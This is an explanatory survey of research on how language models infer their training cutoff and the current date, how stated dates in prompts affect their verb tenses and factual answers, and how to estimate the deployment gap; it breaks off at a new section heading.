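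A model can also estimate its cutoff date from the latest events it can describe. This estimate will tend to be too early, because the training data has less about the last months before the cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues collected answers from 23 models with a published cutoff. Six gave the published month, and 17 gave an earlier date. Claude 3 Opus answered 2021, although its published cutoff is August 2023. In the Claude app, the system prompt would have supplied the right month.

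The last break in the scores of three DeepSeek models came in the same month, July 2024, but their stated cutoffs were September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. Inference from memory therefore cannot fully explain the stated cutoffs. Differences in later training are a more likely cause of the variation.

Qian and colleagues compared four kinds of date. They asked each model for its cutoff, then had it choose a value for each financial fact and label that answer as known or guessed. This let them see when the model's answers stopped being accurate and when it stopped labeling them as known.

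| Model | Published cutoff | Model's own answer | Accurate until | Claims to know until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | July 2024 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 |

Llama's accuracy fell seven quarters before it stopped claiming to know the figures. Changing the threshold barely affected that gap but widened GPT-4o's from one quarter to six, so the GPT-4o dates are less certain.

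GPT-5's dates agree closely, but its statements about which individual facts it knew were much less accurate. It chose the right value for 76% of the facts that counted towards accuracy but claimed to know only 38% of the full set. When it said it did not know a fact, it still chose the right value 61% of the time. For example, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then "guessed" $55.51, which was exactly right.

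## The year a model assumes, and what a stated year changes

A model asked for the current year usually names one even if its context contains no date. In the forum post *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user of Google's model quoted a line of its visible reasoning that described dates in 2025 as "far in the future" and attributed them to the user's clock. When the user objected, the model apologized, but then described 3 April 2025 as "only about a year from now". In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, an informal vote, ten models split between three years. Two of them cited timestamps from March 2026, so some may have received a date that others lacked.

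Van Adrichem and colleagues at Stanford studied where this default year comes from and whether a line in the prompt can replace it. They measured the default year by asking models what year it is and by checking which verbs the models put after a given year. The two measures usually agree in a finished chat model, but they respond very differently to a stated date.

### Asking for the year and reading it from verbs

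The declared year is the year a model gives when asked. For chat models, the researchers used ten instructions, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story about the current year, starting with the current year." They gave base models openings to continue, such as "Today, the year is". They took the most likely answer to each prompt, averaged the ten years and rounded the result.

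The tense-implied year comes from prompts such as "In 1960 there", which don't mention the present at all. The next word is nearly always a verb, and its tense places 1960 before or after the moment of writing. For each year y, the researchers added up the probabilities of the past forms and compared them with those of the present and future forms. The tense-implied year is the first y for which

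> P(was) + P(were) < P(is) + P(are) + P(will)

Present and future are grouped together because English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". In every base model tested, the five words together accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average.

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Prompt | was + were | is + are + will |
|---|---|---|
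| In 1960 there | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| In 2021 there | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| In 2022 there | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| In 2023 there | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| In 2024 there | 0.14 | 0.79 |

The past forms are still ahead in 2022 and fall behind in 2023, so the tense-implied year is 2023.

The switch from past to present also appeared with six other sentence openings and a much longer list of verbs. A further test put the verb before the year, as in "The mood was celebratory in 2019" and "The mood is celebratory in 2019", but it gives weaker support. The probability of both versions rose as the year approached the end of the training data and dropped sharply there, which may largely reflect how often each year appears in the data.

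### Where the two years come from

Across the 13 base models on which the perplexity method did poorly, the tense-implied year differed from the end of the training data by only 0.85 years on average. It was correct for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for OLMo 2 7B. Adding a month to the prompt cut the average error to 0.75 years, but more than half of the remaining total error came from OLMo 2 7B, which gave January 2029, five years too late.

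The match with the cutoff comes from the training data. OLMo 2's data are public, so van Adrichem and colleagues could count how often each year occurs with each verb in a sample from both stages of its pre-training. One count covered only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by a verb, and the other covered any sentence containing both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the definition of the tense-implied year to the raw counts, without using a neural network.

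| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2022 | 2024 |

The models moved when the data moved. Within each stage, the tense-implied year of OLMo 2 1B stayed nearly constant, and it survived fine-tuning.

At the end of pre-training, the year OLMo 2 1B declared averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. The 7B model averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of nearly four years. Both assigned a probability of only about 6% to the years they produced. After supervised fine-tuning, both gave 2023 on all ten prompts, with probabilities between 50% and 60%. The year 2023 was also the most frequent in the fine-tuning data.

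Fine-tuning could have had this effect by supplying the year itself, or by teaching the models to answer questions and so bringing out a year they had already learned. To test which, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B again on altered data. For one version, they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the examples. The resulting model gave 2021 on every prompt that produced a year, but with a probability of only 19%. A control model trained on the unaltered data gave 2023 with a probability of 47.5%.

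For eight other versions, they shifted the four-digit numbers in the data by a constant, ranging from 35 years back to 200 years forward. In all eight, the year the model declared shifted by the same amount, to within a year, so the model trained on data shifted by 200 years gave 2223. Training the models to follow instructions was enough to make their answers consistent, and the years in the examples largely determined which year they gave. Reused conversations can therefore pass on an old default year as well as an old cutoff.

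Fine-tuning on data that look unrelated to dates can also change the year a model gives as the present. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to look for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking examples that would make a small Qwen model answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The test questions included "what year is it?" They found hundreds of such sets, and 85% of them had the same effect on all five other models they tried, although the effects of the datasets in their collection were often modest.

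### Stating another year in the system prompt

van Adrichem and colleagues next tried to replace the default with a system prompt. They used two versions of OLMo 2 1B. The first had ordinary fine-tuning. The second had seen the system prompt "The current year is 2023" during fine-tuning. Each model then received the same sentence with a different year, for every year from 1900 to 2250, which makes 351 targets.

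| Fine-tuning | Declared year matches | Average error of declared year | Tense-implied year matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50.7% | 6.82 years | 1.4% |
| With a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 0.45 years | 1.7% |

The second model had seen only 2023 in its training prompts, yet it learned to repeat almost any year that appeared there. Its verbs hardly responded. Told that the year was 1988, it gave 1988 as the current year, but its tense-implied year was 2022, so it still preferred "In 2010 there was" to "In 2010 there will". (In their comparison of model families, the researchers give slightly different figures for this model, 94.0% and 2.0%.)

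The 1.7% figure represents six of the 351 targets. The tense-implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so all six matches must lie within those twelve years, a success rate of about half in that range. Some of them would have occurred even if the prompt had no effect, because the model's default was already in that range. But when the system prompt gave 2029, the tense-implied year was also 2029, several years later than usual. In deployment, a prompt normally has to shift the year an assistant assumes by a few years, and an average over targets as remote as 1900 and 2250 gives little idea of how well it can do that.

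The researchers repeated the prompt test on OLMo 2 7B and on nine newer chat models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families, without extra fine-tuning.

| Model | Declared year matches | Tense-implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
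| Qwen 3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The split is clearest in Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B, which gave the stated year every time but almost never used verb tenses that matched it. The main exception is Qwen 3.5 27B, whose verb tenses matched for 187 of the 351 targets, far too many for all of them to lie near the end of its training data. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 2B, the tense-implied year matched the stated year more often than the declared year did.

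These results support the researchers' conclusion that a prompt can't reliably shift a model's verbs. The verbs stayed nearly unchanged in OLMo 2 1B and about half of the other models, but that isn't true of models in general. The declared year was also sometimes hard to change. This may be partly due to the scoring, which averages ten answers, so one stray answer can cause a miss. If a model told that it is 1950 answers 1950 nine times and 2023 once, its declared year is 1957, which counts as a miss.

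### Changing the weights

The eight models fine-tuned on shifted years provide another test, since their weights changed and no prompt told them the date. The researchers also tried weight editing, which makes a small calculated change to selected layers so that the model gives a chosen output. One edit targeted the declared year, using a method for changing a single fact and a set of training sentences containing "The current year is". The other changed the links between many years and verb tenses. For this second edit, the researchers used openings such as "In 1960 he" and "During 2030 they", then tested the model on openings with "there" to keep the editing and test examples separate.

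Each cell gives the declared year first and the tense-implied year second.

| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declared year | Edit aimed at verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
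| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the tense-implied year forward, once by almost thirty years, but never back before 2020. Van Adrichem and colleagues count this method as a failure because the tense-implied year matched its target in only one of the eight models. They also measured how closely the verbs fitted the ideal pattern, with past tense for every year before the target and present or future from then on. For the targets 2041 and 2058, the switching point moved but many verbs on either side of it were still wrong, and the fit was worse than if the model had split its probability evenly between the tenses in every year.

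Weight editing changed the model's declared year and the year implied by its tense almost independently. Editing the declared year moved it to all eight targets, while the tense-implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023. Editing tense brought the implied year within six years of every target, while the declared year stayed at 2022 or 2023. After the tense edit for 2223, for example, the model gave 2022 as the current year but preferred the past tense for events in 2100. The researchers don't report applying both edits to one model to move both years together.

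### How the model arrives at each year

A model has a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which every layer updates in turn. To find where OLMo 2 7B stores the difference between past and future years, the researchers ran it on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2030, there". They copied a small part of the activations from one run into the other and checked whether the model's next verb changed to match the copied year.

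Swapping a single value, a weighted combination of the activations at the last token of the year, reliably changed the tense from the fourth layer to the twenty-second. A randomly chosen combination worked for 14% of the pairs, which matches the share in which both years required the same tense. In a network with random weights, the method never worked. Numbers taken from sums, such as the 1789 in "999 - 1 + 1789 is", could replace a year in the early layers but much less often in the later ones. The early layers seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year, and the later layers seem to take the context into account.

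The process resembles how models recall facts. A model that completes "The capital of France is" first builds up information at the token for France and later extracts the answer at the end of the prompt. The researchers switched off parts of OLMo 2 7B and found that its choice of verb depended most on the early layers at the year and the late layers at the last token.

They found no such pattern for the declared year. They asked for it in four ways, including "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and the tokens and layers with the most influence changed with the wording. The first token often had the largest effect, even when it was a word unrelated to time. Language models commonly attend heavily to the first token whatever it is, so its influence reveals little about the year.

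Some of this difference comes from the tasks themselves. "In 1960 there" gives the model a year to sort into past or present, while "What is the current year?" makes the model produce one and has no year token at which a researcher could look for it. Four wordings in one model are too few to rule out a shared mechanism. The weight edits are stronger evidence that the two years are separate, because each edit changed one year and left the other almost unchanged.

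### Whether verbs are a fair measure

The fine-tuning and editing experiments used a model with one billion parameters, and the largest model in the study had 27 billion. Leading commercial models are probably much larger and have much more training in following system prompts. Larger models did not consistently do better in the study. Qwen 3.5 27B had the best result for verbs, but Qwen 3.5 9B did worse than the 2B model and Gemma 3 27B did worse than the 4B. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a leading commercial model.

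A deeper objection is that the fragment "In 2022 there" has no speaker and no date of writing. A base model has learned to continue documents, and the right verb depends on when the document was written. The counts from OLMo 2's training data gave similar years without any model, so the tense-implied year can be understood as a summary of how people wrote about each year in those documents. On this reading, it is not surprising that a system prompt has little effect, because telling a model that it is 1988 does not change how people wrote about 2010.

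But a chat model is supposed to write from the user's present, and most people asked to pretend that it was 1988 would put 2010 in the future tense. Tense errors can misinform users. If an assistant whose date line gives December 2026 says that the 2026 World Cup "will take place" in North America, it misleads the user even if it can state the date correctly. The study measured the probability of the next word after an artificial opening, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in normal replies. A model may do better there, because a longer reply gives it more chances to refer back to the date.

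van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for the assumed year in factual knowledge, and failed to find a consistent one. They gave four versions of OLMo 2 the openings of sentences about 29 events without naming the year, such as "During the Summer Olympics in Los Angeles, there". The models favoured the past tense throughout, including for these Olympics, which are due in 2028. Given the number 2028 instead of the event, the same models would be expected to prefer the present or future.

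Next, the researchers asked the models for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics. Only 4% of the base models' answers were right for 2023, when the training data end, and 81% named a real but older instance. The chat models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave an up-to-date answer 25% of the time. The researchers treat these scattered results as a reason to prefer measuring verb tense. The results also show how narrow that measure is, since a model can sort years into past and future without applying the distinction to events.

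A post on the forum LessWrong, *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, points to a similar gap in larger models. GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" both to the question in the title and when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December. Most people would take "in December" to mean the most recent one. The author saw the same behaviour in GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, but ran few systematic tests. Nobody would normally ask whether mammoths were alive last December, so the questions also invite another reading.

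### Other evidence on how models represent the present

Several groups have used other methods to look for a sense of the present in models. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524, without giving a current date. The larger models distinguished most sharply between years near the present and treated distant years as increasingly alike, much as people do. The paper estimated each model's reference point as the place where neighbouring years were rated least similar. This was 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

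Li and colleagues also found units in the networks that responded more strongly to a number labelled as a year than to the same number without that label. In the larger models, the average activity of these units was lowest near the present. This suggests that the present has a special place in the models' representation of years, but the estimates of its date span 14 years. The researchers considered them too uncertain to use, so they set the reference point to 2025 by hand for their other calculations.

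A stated date affects judgements of this kind. In *Temporal Understanding under Deictic Frame of Reference*, Zhang and Rayz (2025) gave four models a passage with the names removed, a line such as "Current time: 1905", and an event from the passage. The models rated how close the event was to the current time. Ratings peaked at the stated date and fell on both sides, more steeply towards the future. Beyond about 50 years, they became erratic in some models. This shows that models can use a stated present when asked about it directly. But the prompt contained both dates, so a model could do much of the task by subtracting one from the other, whatever year it would otherwise assume.

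Other work concerns how models represent past periods. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that texts from different eras lie along a continuous curve in a model's activations, and that shifting the activations along this curve makes the model produce older vocabulary and ideas. Its most recent era runs from 1700 to today, which is much too coarse to identify a current year. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, lists an error of 84.2 years for Qwen2.5 72B and 6.6 years for the newer Kimi K3. Newer models may therefore be much better at leaving their default period, although representing a past era is a different task from accepting a date line in a prompt.

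*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how a written year acts inside a model. It uses prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the right answer is Real Madrid. If the year is changed to 2020, the right answer is Juventus. In four models with seven or eight billion parameters, the year affected the answer in two ways, both of which played a part in most questions. It changed the activations at the player's name, and information also passed directly from the year to the last token of the prompt.

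Niwa and colleagues then tested whether the year had added a general "2010" component to the name, the same for every person or organisation. This component reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect. Most of the change was specific to the subject of the question, so in these models a written year does not seem to work mainly by switching the whole model to another time. Their prompts put the year directly before the name, whereas a date line may be thousands of words away from the question and doesn't specify which facts it applies to.

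## What can be inferred about today when no date is given

A model with no date in its context usually gives a year it learned in training, often the year its training data end. It could do better by estimating the deployment gap, which is the time between its cutoff and the moment someone is using it. Developers' published dates show roughly how long this gap tends to be.

### Why today is later than the last events a model recalls

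The argument has four premises:

1. People use a model after its training ends. The developer's own tests during training are the main exception.
2. The developer releases the model some months after the training data end, because fine-tuning and safety testing take time.
3. People go on using it for months or years after release.
4. The last months before the cutoff are thinly covered, so the latest events the model recalls well are older than the end of its data.

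It follows that today is probably well after the latest events the model recalls.

The lag in the second premise varies between developers. tianpan.co's *Knowledge Cutoff Is a Silent Production Bug* (2026), an engineer's blog post, puts it at six to eighteen months but gives no source. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives a cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro, which came out that November. Anthropic's lag has recently been shorter. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all have a cutoff of June 2026, and Anthropic (2026) gives their release dates as September and October.

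The time in service varies even more. In June 2026, Anthropic listed available models with cutoffs from August 2023 to January 2026, so at the end of June a user could have chosen a model with a deployment gap of five months or 34 months. The oldest was Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic kept available after its official retirement.

### Estimating the date

The premises translate into a sum:

> estimate of today = last well-remembered month + c + r + s/2

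Here c is the correction for thin coverage, r is the lag from the end of the training data to release, and s is the time in service. The last term is half of s because, if usage is steady, the average request arrives halfway through the model's time in service.

The correction c depends on the starting point. For a model's own recall of the news, tests by Pęzik and colleagues suggest adding one to seven months in most cases. No correction is needed when the starting point is the published end of the training data.

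Claude Opus 4.7 has a cutoff of January 2026, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, gives its release date as 16 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company will not retire it before 16 April 2027. The table uses that minimum of one year in service for both Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.1.

| | Opus 4.7 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| End of training data | End of January 2026 | End of June 2026 |
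| Correction for thin coverage | None | None |
| Lag to release | 2.5 months | 2 months |
| Half of one year in service | 6 months | 6 months |
| Estimate of today | 16 October 2026 | 2 March 2027 |
| Full range | April 2026 to April 2027 | September 2026 to September 2027 |
| Chance that it is 2026 | 71% | 33% |

The best guess at the current year for Fable 5.1 is 2027, a year from which it has no training data. For Opus 4.7, the best guess is 2026, the same year as its cutoff, because its training data end in January and most of its first year in service falls in 2026. On 5 December 2026, the estimated date for Opus 4.7 was seven weeks too early, while its training data had ended ten months before.

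If requests to Opus 4.7 were spread evenly over one year, 80% of them would arrive between late May 2026 and early March 2027. But one year is only the minimum time in service. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.1 in service for 12 months, Sonnet 4.5 for 14 and Claude 3 Haiku for 25, counting from the dates in the models' names. If Opus 4.7 lasts two years, the estimated current date moves to April 2027, and 2027 becomes the most likely year at 50%, compared with 36% for 2026.

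A model could not do this calculation with the figures in the table, because it is released and retired after its training data ends. It would have to rely on what it had learned about earlier models. If Opus 4.7 assumed a lag of six months, for example, it would estimate the date as the end of January 2027 and give the wrong year throughout 2026.

### When use is uneven

People rarely use a model evenly over its time in service. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 six weeks after Opus 4.7, and many people switch to the newest model as soon as they can. If use of Opus 4.7 halved every three months over its year in service, the average request would come three and a half months after release instead of six, and the estimate would move back to the beginning of August 2026.

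Other users shift the average in the opposite direction, because companies that have built a product on one model may keep it until the provider shuts it off. tianpan.co reports that many outside products still used a model with an October 2023 cutoff by default in early 2026. Open models such as Llama have no shut-off date, because anyone with a copy of the weights can keep running them, so half the time in service is not a meaningful number for them.

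A missing date is also a small reason to guess a somewhat later date. The Claude apps supply the date, so a Claude model without one is more likely to be running through the API, perhaps in a program that nobody has updated for some time.

Anything in the conversation dated later than the estimate should override it. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, sphelps asked several models to treat the conversation as their only sample of the world after training and to infer what they could from it, including the date. All the replies drew on what the models described as their own system prompts. The author did not check whether those descriptions were accurate, so the experiment shows that models can reason this way when asked, but not how well they do it.

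### Four replies to "What year is it?"

Suppose a developer sends this question to Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API on 5 December 2026, with no date in the prompt. The model's training data end in July 2025, and Anthropic released the model in October 2025.

The model could reply "It is 2025." This answer is short and a program can use it directly. It was correct for the first two and a half months after release but has been wrong ever since, and it contains no warning for the user. Such errors are hard to notice in a running product because, as tianpan.co points out, the software reports no fault and the mistake appears only when somebody acts on the answer.

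The reply "I cannot know what year it is" is true if knowing requires certainty, and it may prompt the developer to add a date. It is the right reply when a wrong date could do harm, such as when a user asks whether a legal deadline has passed. But it leaves out useful information, since the model's training data rule out 2024 and make 2026 much more likely than 2030. It also fails when the model has to pick a year to finish a task, such as naming a file.

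A third possibility is to estimate the year and state the uncertainty, as in "Probably 2026, but I can't check. My training data end in mid-2025, and people often use models for a year or more after that." The formula gives mid-April 2026 for Haiku 4.5, so the year is right. The user gets a usable answer and an invitation to correct it. However, the answer is longer, a program expecting four digits can't use it, and the estimate depends on release habits that may have changed. Someone who asks in passing may also find the explanation about training data tiresome when a clock is visible on the screen.

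The last option is to call a tool. If a clock is available, calling it is the best option because it gives the exact date. A web search is less direct, and it has a side effect when the user's question is about the past.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested models on legal questions. A model with web search did much better on recent questions than on older ones about the law before an amendment, probably because search engines favour the current version. The paper calls its overall evidence for such a bias mixed.

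A model may also fail to call the tool. In *Gemini api 2.5 flash does old web search*, a developer gave Google's model a search tool and asked who won the 2024 US presidential election. The model inferred from the date, 24 October 2025, that the election was over, but replied that it had no way to search and named no winner. When the search ran, the answers were correct. In *Assist can't get the date right*, a thread about the voice assistant of the home-automation program Home Assistant, one user recommended requiring the model to always call the date tool and never guess.

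A model with access to a clock should read it. Otherwise, a short estimate of the date serves most users better than a refusal or a confident guess. Search queries often don't need a year, and leaving it out avoids having to guess.

### What models do without a date

When van Adrichem and colleagues tested chat models without giving them a date, the models answered with years within one year of the end of their fine-tuning data, which suggests that they make little or no allowance for the time between training and use. OLMo 2 7B, for example, defaulted to 2023, which was already wrong when the Allen Institute released it in November 2024.

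Coding agents do the same. In October 2025, a user of the programming tool Cursor reported in *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?* that its agent put 2024 into search queries, filenames and documents unless told the date, including when asked to "Generate daily log for today." The problem persisted after a change of model. In *Cursor not aware about the date when thinking*, from 2026, a user looking for current best practice found that Cursor's Composer 1.5 had ended a search query with "2024". Such a query tends to return pages from 2024, which can then seem to confirm the year.

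A model that assumes the wrong year can also make errors that don't seem to involve the year, such as booking an appointment on the wrong day. In February 2026, a developer building a booking service reported in *Bug*, a post on OpenAI's forum, that the voice model gpt-realtime usually put "next Tuesday" and similar dates one day late. The dates it gave always matched the weekdays of 2025. For example, on Saturday 14 February 2026, next Tuesday was the 17th, but in 2025 the Tuesday of that week was the 18th.

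Models can also use outdated software versions. tianpan.co (2026) describes tests in which larger models were no better at avoiding outdated library functions, and GPT-3.5 used them most. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, but libraries still change after any model's training data ends. An agent that assumes its training data is current may also "correct" a valid new version number or model name to an older one it recognises. Anthropic reduces this risk in its apps by listing new models in their prompts, but developers who use the API have to supply such names themselves.

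These cases come mostly from users' complaints, so they show that the errors occur but not how often. Access to tools also makes a large difference to whether a model gets the date right. One user in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* got the correct date from Gemini 2.5 Pro in Google's web app, but got May 2024 from the same model in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that the models in the app have tools that can find the date.

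### What developers advise

Most published advice is about supplying the date, not estimating it. The site tianpan.co recommends a date line in the system prompt with the year first, and describes it as necessary but insufficient. From the date, a model can infer that newer library versions probably exist, but not what they contain.

OpenAI itself gives some models the current date. When Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API in August 2025, it answered correctly without his having provided it, with or without a system prompt of his own. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI tells developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it in UTC, the international reference time. The UTC year matches the user's local year except for a few hours around New Year.

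Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) comes closest to general guidance on this problem. It is written for prompts in which the software has filled in the date, so it gives no method for estimating it. But under its rule on unverified facts, Claude should say it doesn't know only if it has "no real basis" for an answer. Applied to the date, this rule favours an estimate over "I cannot know", because the cutoff and the usual deployment gap are a real basis for one.

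## Whether a stated date changes the facts a model gives

Telling a model the year usually changes what year it says it is, but often doesn't change its verb tenses. For most users, it matters more whether the date changes the facts in the answer, which depends partly on the date's purpose in the prompt.

A date in a prompt can set the present, as in "Today is 1 August 2025", or specify the time a question is about, as in "as of 2012". Suppose a user asks "Who is the president of the United States?" The right answer is Donald Trump if the system prompt gives the date as 1 August 2025, and Joe Biden if it gives 1 August 2022. If the user adds "as of 2012", the right answer is Barack Obama in both cases, because the question is no longer about the present.

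A limited question should be easier because it contains the relevant year. With a plain question, the model has to detect that the answer depends on the date and then use the date line.

### Answers from earlier years

Models often give answers that are older than the latest information in their training data. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Set the Clock*, on models that are now obsolete. They used Wikipedia tables to build 20,148 questions, such as which team won the UEFA Europa League, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. They then scored each model's answers by their word overlap with the correct answers for each year. Llama 2 70B's training data ends in September 2022, but its answers best matched those for 2019.

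The researchers tried two ways to get the model to give answers for a target year. In prompts, they added "as of year 2022, the answer is" and five sample questions with the answers for 2022. For fine-tuning, they used 5,000 questions with the target year's answers and no date in the text. They chose questions that the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so that training would bring out existing knowledge more than add new facts.

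| Llama 2 70B | Score against 2021 answers | Score against 2022 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No date | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| Prompted for 2021 | 25.9 | 19.7 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 |
| Fine-tuned for 2021 | 29.2 | 20.8 |
| Fine-tuned for 2022 | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Prompting and fine-tuning both moved the answers towards the target year. Much of the prompts' effect came from the sample answers. With those samples and no stated year, the score for 2022 was 27.6, compared with 24.4 with the stated year and samples unrelated to time. Fine-tuning also worked for the more distant past. A model trained on answers from 2010 scored 2.8 times as high on that year as the original model.

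Zhao and colleagues looked more closely at 6,619 questions whose answers had changed since 2019. Fine-tuning for 2022 raised the number of right answers from 332 to 1,015. Answers that were wrong for every year fell only from 4,076 to 4,070, so almost all of the net gain came from fewer outdated answers. That fits the idea that the model already had many of the newer facts but did not use them.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tried to measure how often a model prefers an old fact over a newer one it knows. They tested four small base models on 8,746 changes of office-holder, including heads of government, chief executives and football coaches, and kept only the changes for which a dated question showed that the model knew the newer name. When the question had no date, the models preferred the older name in 4% to 10% of these changes. Adding a one-line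 date restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of those cases.

### Vietnam's 2025 reform

The pattern is much stronger in *ViAdminShift*, which tests recent commercial models on Vietnam's administrative reform of 1 July 2025. The reform cut the number of provinces from 63 to 34, abolished the 696 districts and replaced 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321. Official tables list the right answer for every place, and the 11 provinces left unchanged serve as a control.

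In a typical question, the researchers asked in Vietnamese which province Hòa Hiệp commune is in, giving its old district and province, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu. Since the 2025 reform, the answer has been Ho Chi Minh City. They asked such questions with no cue, with "as of" and a month that fell after the reform, and with the words "after the 2025 reorganization".

They tested 67 models and counted a model as knowing the reform if, when the question mentioned the reform, it gave only the new province for at least half of the test places. Twenty models passed. The others may give old answers simply because they lack the new information, and for most of them neither cue helped.

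The 20 models that passed had the information but seldom used it without a cue. With no cue, 14 of them each gave only the new province in at most 11% of answers. Stating a date raised six of the 20 to 100%. It helped some models much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave only the new province in 20% of answers with a date and 78% when the question mentioned the reform.

Mentioning the reform can inflate a score, though, because it reveals that something changed. MiniMax-M3, which did not pass, went from 0% to 43% when the question mentioned the reform, probably by guessing which neighbouring province had absorbed the old one. A date does not give that hint, so the researchers consider it the fairer cue. Both cues also led Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to assign places in unchanged provinces to a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on unchanged provinces by about 20 points.

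Somebody who asks about a commune in a district that no longer exists may well want the answer from before the reform. To check this, the researchers also asked about places by their new names, without a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 then put the new province first in 85% to 93% of answers, so they seem to have been following the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform, which looks more like a fixed default.

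### The date in the system prompt and in the question

The researchers planned their experiments on the position of the date after seeing the main results. They ran each condition once, mostly on 80 places. That is too few to detect differences much below 20 points, though many of the effects were far larger.

With reasoning turned off, adding "Today is" and a date after the reform to the system prompt had little effect. Ten of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of answers. Putting an "as of" date in the question made such answers less common in all eight models compared, and the rate for GPT-6 was 74 percentage points lower. With reasoning turned on and the "as of" date in the question, seven of eight models never gave only the old province.

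*ViAdminShift* suggests that these results come from the difference between setting the present and limiting a question, and they fit that explanation. But the date's position also matters. Moving the same "Today is" sentence from the system prompt into the question reduced old-only answers in six of the eight models. Moving "as of" from the question into a system-prompt instruction left it useful for only three. A date seems to work best close to the question, whether it sets the present or limits the question.

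Giving the models a clock tool didn't solve the problem. Five of six models without reasoning never called it unless told to. When the researchers put the tool's result into the conversation themselves, 69% to 99% of answers still gave only the old province.

They also tried an earlier date, 1 January 2025, which was six months before the reform. With that date in the system prompt, all 16 models they tested gave the old province alone in 80% to 100% of answers. For 12 of the 16, the result would look nearly the same whether they applied the date or ignored it, because they gave 89% to 100% old-only answers with no date at all, which left room for a rise of at most 11 percentage points.

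The other four were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta. Their old-only rates without an added date ranged from 6% to 70%, so they could rise or fall. The earlier date raised the range to 80–100%, and a date after the reform lowered it to 0–38%. Opus 5.5's rate rose from 6% to at least 80% when it was told it was January 2025, which is hard to explain unless the date affected the answer.

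The results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 show why the other 12 can't count as evidence that models ignore dates. Without a date, both gave the old province almost every time, so an earlier date could not visibly change their answers. When the system prompt gave a date after the reform, the share of answers naming only the old province fell to 14% for Opus 4.7 and 1% for Opus 5.

Muse-Glimmer allowed a more direct test because its chat template normally inserts a cutoff and today's date. With the normal template, the model gave only the new province in 55% of answers. With both lines removed, it gave only the new province in 9% of answers and only the old one in 89%. With both lines kept but the date changed to one before the reform, it gave only the old province in 99%.

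### Telling a model that its cutoff is earlier

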